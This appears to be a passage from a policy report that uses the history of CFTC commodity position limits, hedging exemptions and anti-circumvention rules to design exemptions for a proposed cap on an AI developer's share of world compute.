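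The dealers had a reasonable case for some exemption. Their customers often want protection that no exchange offers. Goldman Sachs' *Discussions with the CFTC* (2010) gives the example of jet fuel on the American Gulf Coast and explains that dealers generally cover such contracts with standard futures. Without an exemption, a dealer might have to turn away an airline that really needed protection. That argument doesn't apply to the pension fund, which had no commodity business.

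### What the Senate found in the wheat market

In June 2009, Senators Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, published the results of a year-long investigation into wheat trading. Their main target was index traders, who bought wheat futures to cover index investments they had sold to others. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On Excessive Speculation in the Wheat Market*, these traders held about 30,000 Chicago wheat contracts in 2004 and 220,000 in 2008. From 2006 on, they held 35 to 50 percent of all outstanding contracts.

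The CFTC had allowed some traders to hold 10,000, 26,000 or 53,000 contracts instead of the standard limit of 6,500. Six traders together had permission to hold up to 130,000, more than three times the 39,000 allowed under the standard limit.

The investigators blamed index traders for a growing gap between wheat futures prices and the price of actual wheat. The two prices should converge when a contract expires, but the average gap at expiry rose from 13 cents a bushel in 2005 to $1.53 in 2008. A gap that large can make a hedge fail. If the local price falls to $5 while the futures price ends at $6.53, the farmer in the earlier example loses $26,500 on the ten contracts and sells the crop for $250,000, which leaves $223,500 instead of the expected $300,000.

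The subcommittee asked the CFTC to phase out the exemptions and return index traders to a limit of 6,500 contracts, or 5,000 if the problem continued. Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, called the report "timely and significant" in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (2009). That August, the agency withdrew the two letters from 2006, but the dealers' exemption lasted much longer.

Index trading could have stayed high even without the exemptions. The limit applies to each trader separately, so 34 traders within the standard limit could have held all 220,000 contracts. The subcommittee objected to index traders as a group, but position limits do not cap the combined holdings of unrelated traders.

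### Did index funds move prices?

The Senate figures show that index trading and the price gap grew together, but not that one caused the other. Economists have since tested the connection in different ways.

In *The Impact of Index and Swap Funds on Commodity Futures Markets*, Irwin and Sanders (2010) tested whether changes in index traders' positions helped predict later changes in price or volatility. They used weekly CFTC data from 2006 to 2009 on 12 agricultural and two energy markets. If the funds had been pushing prices up, large purchases should often have come before rises. They found no such pattern strong enough to support the claim that index funds had caused a price bubble. Their evidence is better for farm products than for oil and gas, where the data on index positions were poor. The method could also miss an effect that appeared and ended within the same week.

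Henderson, Pearson and Wang (2015), in *New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets*, looked at individual purchases instead. Banks sell notes whose value depends on a commodity's price, and they buy futures to hedge when they price a note. The date of the purchase depends mainly on the sale of the note, so a price rise on that day is unlikely to be a response to news about the commodity. Futures prices rose around these dates, typically by a few tenths of a percent. This is good evidence that a bank's hedging can move a price, although these rises on particular days are far smaller than the doubling of wheat prices before 2008.

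In *Futures Market Failure?*, Garcia, Irwin and Smith traced the gap that the Senate investigators found to the exchange's own rules, which set the fee for storing wheat under a futures contract too low. When storage elsewhere cost more, traders would pay extra for a contract that came with cheap storage. This probably explains the gap better than index trading does. The fact that the exemption let investors get around a limit is therefore a stronger argument against it than the harm in the wheat market.

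### The Dodd-Frank mandate and the 2012 ruling

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the CFTC to set limits for more commodities and to include swaps. In 2011 the agency adopted a rule for 28 commodities, including oil and natural gas. The rule would also have narrowed the hedging exemptions and tightened the treatment of connected traders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Vacates Position Limit Rules* (2012).

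Two financial trade associations sued, and on 28 September 2012, two weeks before the first limits were due to start, a federal court in Washington struck down the rule in *International Swaps and Derivatives Association v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012).

The dispute was about the words "as appropriate" and "necessary". The CFTC argued that Congress had ordered it to set limits, so it did not first have to find that they were needed. The associations replied that the act still required that finding for each commodity. The judge thought both readings were reasonable. Stern's summary of the case explains that courts at that time often deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The CFTC conceded that it could not claim this deference, because it had treated the law as clear and had not used its own judgement to choose between the readings. The National Law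 Review's *DC District Court Rejects CFTC's Position Limits Rule* says the judge objected to the missing findings, not to the substance of the rule.

The FCC lost its cable cap because it could not justify the 30 percent figure, while the CFTC lost its new position limits because it had not first shown that any limit was necessary. Skadden's *Court Vacates CFTC Position Limit Rules* (2012) points out that older limits on nine farm contracts stayed in force. A legislature that wants a compute cap could avoid the CFTC's problem by stating whether the regulator must set one or may decide that none is needed.

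### The 2020 rule

The CFTC published new proposals in 2013 and 2016 and adopted a rule on 15 October 2020 by three votes to two, as Fatka (2020) reported in *CFTC finalizes position limits rule*. The rule covers 25 commodities, and this time the agency found that limits on each of them were necessary.

The rule raised many of the limits. For Chicago wheat, the limit outside the delivery month rose from 12,000 contracts to 19,300, about three times the figure in the Senate's report. For natural gas, the delivery-month limit on cash-settled contracts applies separately to each of three exchanges and to private swaps, so a trader may hold 2,000 contracts in each of the four, or 8,000 in total.

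The CFTC also expanded the list of approved hedges from six to 11, according to Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*. The new entries cover hedges by agents, expected mineral royalties, expected payments for services, certain commodity options and "anticipated merchandising". Anticipated merchandising is the hardest to verify. It lets a merchant hedge wheat that it expects to buy and resell but has neither bought nor sold, so there is no grain or contract to check. The CFTC limited this hedge to merchants and to 12 months' supply. It also removed a 12-month restriction on hedging future production.

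A trader with a listed hedge is automatically exempt from the federal limit but must still apply to the exchange for an exemption from the exchange's own limit. For an unlisted hedge, the exchange decides first, and its exemption stands unless the CFTC objects, normally within ten days. The CFTC has stopped collecting some of the forms on which hedgers reported their physical business and relies more on what they tell the exchanges.

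By contrast, the rule became stricter about financial risk. It removed the word "normally", so a hedge of a physical commodity must now always be connected to producing, selling or using that commodity. The exemption that began with the pension fund's swap ended on 1 January 2023, after more than 31 years.

The CFTC kept a narrower version of the exemption for dealers whose customers are genuine hedgers. If a flour mill uses a swap to fix the price of its wheat, the bank that sells the swap can treat its own futures as a hedge. A bank that sells the same swap to a pension fund gets no exemption. The mill must state in writing that its side of the swap qualifies, and the bank may not assume this from the mill's line of business. The bank may rely on the statement in good faith unless it knows something that would make a reasonable person doubt it.

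The treatment of swaps is less settled. A swap counts toward the limits only if its important terms are identical to those of a covered futures contract. FIA argues that a swap settled in cash fails this test when the futures contract ends in delivery of the commodity, but CFTC staff told the association informally in 2022 that such a swap could still count. FIA and another association asked for a formal decision that December. As of March 2026 the agency had not given one, so traders have had to interpret the rule themselves.

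Britain changed its system on 6 July 2026. Exchanges now set the limits, under the regulator's supervision, for 14 critical contracts and related contracts. Financial firms can get an exemption when they pass on a customer's hedge, and every exemption has a ceiling. A ceiling would have limited the American exemptions in the wheat market, which grew with customers' demand.

### Whose positions count together

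Without an aggregation rule, a trader could avoid any of these limits by dividing its contracts among several companies. The CFTC therefore adds a company's positions to those of anyone who controls its trading or owns at least 10 percent of the company. Either control or ownership is enough, whereas the Texas power law refers to plants that a company owns "and" controls.

The 10 percent test can be severe. Suppose a company holds 12,000 wheat contracts and owns a tenth of a trading firm that holds 8,000. The company must count all 8,000, even though its financial interest in them is equivalent to only 800. This brings its total to 20,000, which is over the 19,300 limit.

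An owner can avoid this result by showing that the two businesses trade independently. Neither may know about the other's trading decisions, and each must have developed its own trading system. They may not share the employees who control trading, and their risk systems may not pass trading information to those employees. They also need written procedures to keep their trading information separate, including the use of separate locations. Another exemption covers some investors whose accounts are run by independent managers.

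The rule also covers people who hold or control several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies". Otherwise an investor could spread one large bet over many funds while owning less than 10 percent of each.

The CFTC's staff have relaxed much of this. The rule requires an owner to file a notice before relying on the exemption for independent businesses, but under letters that began in 2017, the owner has to file only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then has five business days to do so. The test of independence covers only trading in futures and similar contracts. The CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022) requires aggregation for identical strategies only if someone uses them to "willfully circumvent" the limits.

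In June 2025 three industry groups, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), asked for another extension. They argued that the letters made the exemptions practical and still let the CFTC check who qualified. The staff granted it the next month. Earlier extensions expired on set dates, but this one lasts until a new rule replaces it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). Dechert's *CFTC Publishes Its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026) mentions no plan for such a rule. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) acknowledges that traders do not submit the reports set out in the aggregation rule and calls its estimate of the paperwork "hypothetical".

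This saves honest companies a lot of paperwork, but it makes the rule less useful for finding evasion. An official has to suspect a connection between two traders before asking about it, and the notices were one way to learn of such connections.

Anti-evasion provisions fill some of the gaps. The 2020 rule excludes contracts on a broad commodity index from the limits, but counts them if a trader uses them wilfully to evade a limit. Wilful evasion is hard to prove, because the trader can usually offer another reason for the trade. Exceeding a limit is much easier to prove, because the trader's intent is irrelevant. In September 2024, for example, the CFTC fined a commodity dealer $1.5 million for holding more than 2,000 contracts in a natural gas market without meeting the terms of an exemption.

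### An exemption for safety research

If an AI developer claimed an exemption for safety research, its chips would look the same whatever they were doing, much like the grain company's contracts. A regulator can compare the grain company's 8,000 contracts with its 40 million bushels of stored wheat, but it could not check the developer's claim in this way because there is no natural quantity of safety research that a company needs.

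For some kinds of work, the law could cap the exemption at a measurable amount. For example, it could exempt the testing of a named model, up to 5 percent of the compute used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the exemption would cover 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about two weeks on 10,000 H100s. The percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, but an auditor could check compliance with it. Open-ended research into how models work would be closer to anticipated merchandising and would need a separate ceiling.

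Safety research also differs from hedging because a safety project can make the model more capable as well. A farmer who hedges gives up the gain from a price rise, so a true hedge cannot also be a profitable bet on the same wheat. The dealer's swap is the better comparison, because its futures hedged one party's risk and carried out another party's speculative bet.

A developer could arrange its research in the same way. It might pay an independent laboratory to study why AI agents make dangerous mistakes in long programming tasks. This is safety research for the laboratory, but the developer could then use the results to train a model to program better. An exemption based only on the laboratory's purpose would not account for that use, just as the CFTC's staff considered the dealer's risk in 1991 and not the pension fund's. The regulator would need to know who receives the results and what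 they do with them, and the law could require the developer to sign a statement about both. Under American commodities law, a knowingly false statement in an application to an exchange is a crime.

The wheat exemption also grew without the full commission voting on each step. Staff approved one swap, then similar ones, then funds that were not hedging at all, and each decision went only slightly further than the last. A list of approved safety work would face the same pressure, because developers would regularly have new projects that resembled the old ones. A law could let staff approve new kinds of project for a year at a time and require a public vote to make them permanent. It could also require the regulator to publish how much compute each developer had exempted, so that outsiders would notice if the exemption became larger than the limit.

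## How the caps compare, and what exemptions do to them

Anyone who writes a limit on size has to decide what to count, what to compare it with, whose holdings to add together and when to check. The table compares these decisions for nine laws and proposals, some of which set thresholds or ceilings rather than share caps.

| Limit | Quantity limited | Measured against | Who counts as one holder | When it applies | Main exemptions | Who can change it | Outcome |
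|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a model | Fixed 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider | Once the provider knows the model will pass the threshold | Military use, research, testing before release | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force; its reach over testing is in dispute |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Fixed 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | The developer, plus affiliates for revenue only | From the start of a large training run | Very few | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
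| 2025 chip export rule | A company's chips in each place | The company's own chips | The company, its parents and subsidiaries | All the time | Small orders, from the country quotas | Commerce Department | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Training compute of a run | Fixed 10^24 FLOP | Whoever does the run | Before and during each run | Existing models, approved narrow systems | Technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes | Proposal |
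| 70-25-5 split | Compute for capabilities research | The developer's own compute | Each frontier developer | All the time | Customer use, published safety research | Government | Proposal |
| Television cap | Households in an owner's markets | All American television households | Anyone with a countable interest, often 5% of the votes | When a licence is granted or changes hands | UHF discount, waivers | FCC or only Congress (in dispute) | FCC voted to abolish it in 2026; courts may restore it |
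| Bank deposit cap | Deposits | All insured American deposits | A bank and its insured affiliates | At an interstate merger | Internal growth, failing banks | Congress | In force; two banks are above it |
| Texas power cap | Generating capacity | Capacity that can supply the region | A company and its affiliates | All the time | Auctioned capacity, some older plants | Texas Legislature | In force; the largest owner has about 18% |
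| Commodity position limits | Futures and similar contracts | A fixed number for each commodity | Anyone who controls the trading or owns 10% | All the time | Genuine hedging | CFTC | In force; narrower for dealers since 2023 |

The television and deposit caps are relatively easy to enforce because companies need the regulator's approval for a purchase, but the caps do little to limit other kinds of growth. The Texas and commodity limits apply all the time, so regulators need regular reports. A compute cap would also require regular reports, since developers grow mainly by ordering and renting chips.

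The percentage caps that legislatures set have lasted longest. The 10 percent deposit cap dates from 1994 and the 20 percent Texas cap from 1999, and the television cap stayed at 39 percent for 22 years. Courts struck down two limits that agencies had set, the cable cap and the 2011 position limits. These are few cases, though, and a cap can remain in force for decades without restraining anyone much.

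### The arithmetic of an exemption

Suppose a law caps each developer's counted compute at a fraction c of the world's total, and a fraction e of one developer's compute is exempt. If the developer holds a share H of the total, its counted share is (1 − e)H. It complies as long as

H ≤ c / (1 − e).

If the cap is 20 percent and 60 percent of a developer's compute is exempt, the developer may hold half of the world's compute (0.20 / 0.40). The limit rises faster as the exempt share grows. It is 25 percent when a fifth of the developer's compute is exempt, 40 percent when half is, and 100 percent when four-fifths is. The UHF discount followed the same formula with an exempt share of one-half, so a 39 percent cap allowed a reach of 78 percent.

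A drafter could remove exempt compute from the total as well. If a is the exempt fraction of all the world's compute, the condition becomes

H ≤ c × (1 − a) / (1 − e).

When every holder has the same exempt fraction, a equals e and the limit is c again. If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents and 60 percent of everyone's compute is exempt, the counted total is six million. Under a 20 percent cap, a developer may then hold 1.2 million counted and 1.8 million exempt, for a total of three million, or 20 percent of the world's compute.

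The correction works less well when developers have different shares of their compute exempt. If 40 percent of the world's compute is exempt, the counted total is nine million, and each developer may hold 1.8 million of it. A developer with 60 percent of its compute exempt may then hold 4.5 million in all, or 30 percent of the world's compute. A young laboratory with few customers and 10 percent exempt may hold two million, or 13 percent. If the exempt compute had stayed in the total, the laboratory could have held 22 percent. Removing it restrains companies with many customers but also tightens the limit on their research-heavy rivals. That might suit a law meant to slow research, but it would be a poor result for one meant to help newcomers.

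A ceiling on the exemption is more reliable. If a developer's exempt compute may not exceed 5 percent of the world's total, the developer can hold at most 20 + 5 = 25 percent of that total. If exempt compute may not exceed 5 percent of the developer's own compute, the maximum is lower, at 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21 percent of the world's total.

These formulas assume that developers keep using exempt chips for exempt work. A developer that lawfully held half of the world's compute could move all of it to research overnight and operate at two and a half times the cap until someone detected the change.

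### How different exemptions have fared

Exemptions based on purpose have been the hardest to keep narrow. The hedging exemption was meant for businesses such as farms and grain merchants, but some traders eventually had permission to hold 53,000 wheat contracts, about eight times the standard limit. A purpose is easiest to check when it leaves physical evidence, such as grain in storage. The AI Act has an exemption for testing, which leaves no such evidence, and lawyers already disagree with a Commission official about whether the exemption covers a test that harms outsiders.

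A size exemption limits how large each exempt item can be. A Texas power company would need more than 20,000 plants of one megawatt each to match the capacity that the cap allows. But many small amounts can add up, as small chip orders could have done under the 2025 export rule. Barnett describes a technical version of this problem, in which developers could complete a very large run if they learned to train one model across many clusters, each too small for inspectors to monitor.

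There is less evidence about exemptions for particular holders. New York's exemption for universities has little practical effect yet, but it is useful that it covers only academic research. Otherwise, a company could get its own training run exempted by paying a university to host it.

Exemptions for a technology tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone, as the UHF discount did after the switch to digital broadcasting. The 1994 deposit cap also left out savings institutions until 2010. The AI Act's exemption for open models is safer because it no longer applies once a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

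The emergency exemption for failing banks worked as Congress intended, since regulators found a buyer for First Republic at once. But the buyer, JPMorgan, kept its larger share of deposits permanently. The effect of exempting existing holdings also depends on whether the exemption ends. Europe's allowance for older AI models expires in August 2027, whereas the draft treaty would let today's leading developers keep their advantage for as long as its ceiling lasted. Any such exemption gives companies a reason to do as much as possible before a limit starts. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that companies might prepare for a pause by generating training data to use later.

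### How a cap loses its force

Loose wording can weaken a cap even if the number stays the same. Examples include the Texas phrase "own and control" and the two-part test in the 2022 chip controls. The remedy is to correct the text, as American officials did for the chip controls within a year.

Regulators weaken a cap when they grant waivers. Nexstar needed a waiver to buy Tegna, and CFTC staff issued letters allowing two index funds to exceed the wheat limits. Waivers also make a cap more political. The AI Futures Project likes compute limits partly because they apply equally to every frontier company, but a regulator that can grant waivers can favour one company over another. Publishing the reasons for each waiver and setting a fixed end date would make waivers harder to abuse.

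An exemption can also remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that every training-compute threshold come with a way to update it, and exemptions need one too. An expiry date is the simplest method because the companies that benefit then have to argue for renewal. The UHF discount had no expiry date, so the FCC had to justify removing it long after UHF signals had caught up with VHF.

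Growth in the exempt activity is harder to notice, since no official has to decide anything. Index traders' wheat positions grew about sevenfold in four years, with only small changes to the rules. Exempt uses of compute could grow in the same way. Dean and Larsen describe a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities work. If a 20 percent cap counted only that work, the company could hold about 30 percent of the world's compute. They also describe a company that is slowing down and uses 20 percent of its compute for capabilities work. Under the same cap, that company could hold all of the world's compute.

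This creates a conflict between a share cap and an allocation limit. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent limit on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Even if a company that obeyed this limit owned every chip in the world, it would use only 15 percent of them for capabilities work, so it could never exceed a cap of 20 percent of the world's compute that counted only that work. For both rules to have an effect, a government would have to apply the share cap to all of a developer's compute or limit the exempt part.

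### General clauses against circumvention

Drafters cannot foresee every arrangement, so some laws forbid circumvention in general terms. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, which the European Union (2022) adopted for the largest online platforms, contains two such rules. A company may not split up its services to stay below the act's numerical thresholds. A platform that the act already covers may not undermine effective compliance by contract, technical design or any other means. The first rule depends on the company's purpose, and the second depends mainly on the effect of its conduct.

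Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, explain why such a clause is useful. When a law forbids one practice, a platform has a strong incentive to find another with the same result, and updating the law each time is slow. They propose that officials first identify the market effect the original duty was meant to have, then study whether the effect of the suspicious practice defeats that aim.

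Suppose a developer has reached its compute cap, and a partner buys another 500,000 chips under a contract to run only the developer's jobs on them for five years. The cap is meant to limit how much compute one developer can direct, and the contract lets the developer direct more, so under this test the chips should count toward the cap. But Franck and Peitz think the clause should generally not cover a platform that redesigns its whole business, even if the effects are similar. By the same reasoning, a developer that responded to a compute cap by inventing better algorithms would not be circumventing it.

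An American merger rule depends on the companies' purpose. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large mergers and wait before completing them. Under Rule 801.90, officials must ignore any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty and judge the substance of the deal. The official text (Federal Trade Commission, 2010) gives the example of an owner who sells 20 hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million reporting threshold, but officials would treat them as one sale of $60 million.

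In 2016 Canon used a more elaborate structure to buy a medical company from Toshiba. It paid roughly $6 billion for one non-voting share and some options, while a company created for the deal bought all the voting shares for $900 and held them for Canon. Toshiba had an honest business reason, since it needed the money quickly, but FTC staff say this was no defence because the benefit came from delaying the report. Canon and Toshiba each paid a penalty of $2.5 million, which is a weak deterrent at about 0.04 percent of the price.

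The staff also explain that a company may deliberately buy less than the threshold, provided the smaller purchase doesn't conceal a larger one. The rule therefore enforces the existing definition of a reportable deal without widening it. A similar clause in a compute law could prevent a developer from evading the law by dividing its chips among shell companies. It would not help if the law counted only chips that a developer both owned and controlled, and the chips' owner really was a separate company.

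*When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, finds that officials have used the rule only sporadically and in fairly clear cases. In the 1980s, for example, some investors had banks buy shares and hold them under agreements that let the investors take them over later. A developer could make almost the same arrangement with a cloud company, using chips instead of shares.

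Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs inference chips, is less clear. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired Groq's chief executive and core engineers. Neither a nonexclusive licence nor hiring normally requires a report, so the companies did not file one. Two senators suggested in March 2026 that Nvidia had avoided the law. HSF Kramer thinks the rule should not apply, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others, but concedes that the line is "necessarily imprecise".

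This uncertainty might lead a developer to abandon a harmless project while a less cautious rival goes ahead with a doubtful one. For example, a developer with 19 percent of the world's compute might want a ten-year contract with a data-centre company, and its lenders would need to know whether the chips would count toward the cap. The Digital Markets Act lets a platform ask the Commission whether its planned measures are good enough, though the Commission may decline to examine them. A compute regulator could promise to answer within 60 days and to stand by that answer unless the developer had misled it.

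A compute law could also use one test for counting chips and another for punishing developers. Chips would count whenever an arrangement gave a developer practically the same use of them as ownership would, whatever the developer's reasons. The regulator would fine the developer only if it had hidden the arrangement or meant to evade the cap. A developer that made an honest mistake would lose some chips but would not be fined.

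### A specimen cap of 20 percent

A law might forbid any AI developer to own or control more than 20 percent of the world's AI compute, or three million of 15 million H100-equivalents. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to design a threshold around the outcome they want. The aim of this cap is to prevent one developer from gaining power that no rival could match, so an exemption should not let a developer build up chips that it could quickly use for its own purposes.

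The Digital Markets Act offers a model for handling exemption requests. The Commission can exempt a platform from a duty only for reasons of public health or public security, and it must explain its decision and review it at least once a year. The act also puts the burden of proof on companies that pass its thresholds. According to a 2026 European Union document, Apple reported in November 2025 that its advertising and maps services had passed them. Apple had to argue why the act should not cover these services, and the Commission had 45 working days to assess whether Apple had substantiated its claims.

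A developer can prove what its chips are doing only if it keeps good records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. The specimen cap would therefore count a chip in full if the developer could not document its use.

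The table shows one possible set of terms. The percentages are illustrations, and a real law would need evidence for them.

| Compute that may be left out | Ceiling | Expiry | What the public sees | Who must prove the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leased to unrelated customers | 10% of the world's compute | End of the lease | Amount and length of leases | Owner |
| Compute of an independent laboratory in which a company has invested | Stake of 20% | One year, renewable | Stakes above 5% | Investor |
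| Sudden growth in customer use | 3% of the world's compute | One year | Amount each quarter | Developer |
| Safety research | 5% of the developer's own compute | One year, renewable | Amount, projects and results | Developer |
| Government work | 2% of the world's compute | End of the contract | Total amount | Government agency |
| Training of open models | No exemption | – | – | – |

A developer that fully used the allowances for customers, safety research and government work could hold (20 + 3 + 2) / 0.95, or about 26 percent. Capping the three allowances at a combined five percentage points would keep every developer at or below 25 percent, not counting chips it leased to others.

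#### Owned and leased chips

Google's chips would put it about 750,000 H100-equivalents over the cap. It could comply by leasing that many to unrelated customers for at least a year, on terms that prevented it from taking them back. The chips would then count towards the customers that controlled them. Without a ceiling on this exemption, a cloud company could own most of the world's compute as long as it leased enough of it out. Owning the chips would still give the company power, because every lease ends and the owner decides who gets them next. With the ceiling on leases and the joint five-point ceiling on the other allowances, no company that develops AI could own more than 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 percent.

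The regulator would also have to choose the period over which to average a developer's compute use. If a 20 percent cap applied to the average over a 13-week quarter, a developer that used 15 percent of the world's compute for 11 weeks could use 47.5 percent for the other two. That would be enough time for a very large training run, so a weekly average would be much safer.

#### Cloud partners and investors

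The commodity rule, which adds together the positions of companies linked by a 10 percent stake, would be severe if applied to compute. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used 18.5 percent of the world's compute. If the regulator treated them as one holder because of Google's investment in Anthropic, they would have almost no room to grow under the cap, even though they compete with each other.

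An exemption for independent laboratories is therefore reasonable, but the investor should have to prove that independence. It would have to show that it has no say in the laboratory's research, shares no research managers with it and has no option to take over its chips. Each investor should file this evidence every year without waiting for a request, since CFTC staff gave up a useful source of information when they stopped requiring such notices. The 20 percent ceiling on the stake is partly arbitrary, but it would save the regulator from arguing about independence when an investor owns nearly half of a laboratory.

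The law could adapt the FCC's "equity/debt plus" rule to cover partners that have influence without owning shares. The exemption for small stakes would not apply to these partners.

#### Inference

Exempting all inference would weaken the caps most. A developer that split its compute evenly between serving customers and research could then hold 40 percent of the world's total. Counting only half of inference, as the FCC did with UHF audiences, would still let the same developer hold about 27 percent. There is also no obvious principled reason to choose half.

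A broad exemption was also unnecessary at the end of 2025, when even the largest developer used well under three million H100-equivalents. A narrower exemption could help if a popular product suddenly pushed a developer over the cap. It would let the developer use up to 450,000 more H100-equivalents for a year, but only to serve customers and not to produce training data. During that year, the developer could license its model to other companies to run on chips they controlled.

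The expiry date matters most, because a temporary exemption gives the developer time to move customers without a sudden loss of service. The developer might still ask for repeated extensions, which a regulator would find hard to refuse if millions of people depended on the product. Publishing the amount every quarter would at least give rivals and customers time to prepare.

#### Safety research

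A small exemption for safety research would weaken the cap only slightly. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 4 percent of its compute for research with minimal benefits for capabilities. Exempting that work would raise its limit from 3 million to 3.125 million H100-equivalents. A company that filled its entire 5 percent allowance with mislabelled work would gain only about 158,000. With the exemption, a developer at the cap would not have to take chips from its products to study safety.

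Publishing the results would discourage mislabelling, but publishing some safety work would reveal secrets or help attackers. For research that a company cannot publish, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much the company would gain from using the findings in its own frontier models. A regulator could exempt the work only if the estimate was low. These estimates would be rough, so the ceiling would still be necessary. Yearly renewal would keep the list of eligible projects from growing automatically, though it would be a nuisance for research that takes several years.

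#### Government work

Chips that a government owns and operates would not need an exemption, because they would not belong to the developer. A developer that runs military or intelligence work on its own chips is a harder case. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let outsiders track the chips in sensitive military data centres, so a cap that counted them could be difficult to enforce.

Yet these chips may be the most worrying to exempt. A company with both a large commercial business and control over a country's military AI would have the kind of power the cap is meant to prevent. The exemption should therefore have a low ceiling and end with the contract. It should cover running models for the agency but not training models the developer could later sell.

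The agency should certify the amount, since it knows what it ordered and has less reason than the developer to exaggerate. It might still exaggerate to help a favoured supplier, so inspectors with security clearance would need to check the figure. The public could see each developer's total without learning what the chips were doing.

#### Open models

One reason to exempt the training of open models is that publishing a model's weights shares its abilities with rivals, which reduces the concentration of power. But the developer keeps its chips, and it could publish a modest model while withholding its best methods.

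Safety is a further objection, because a cap that rewarded publication would encourage developers to release models that were too dangerous to publish. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks, though that argument applies more directly to a safety law than to a share cap.

The exemption is unworkable in any case because the developer would need the extra chips during training, when it could only promise to publish the model. Suppose it had three million H100-equivalents counted toward the cap and used another million to train a model it had promised to publish. At 40 percent of peak speed, the extra chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. If the developer then decided not to publish, the regulator could fine it and take away the extra chips, but the developer would still have the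 model.
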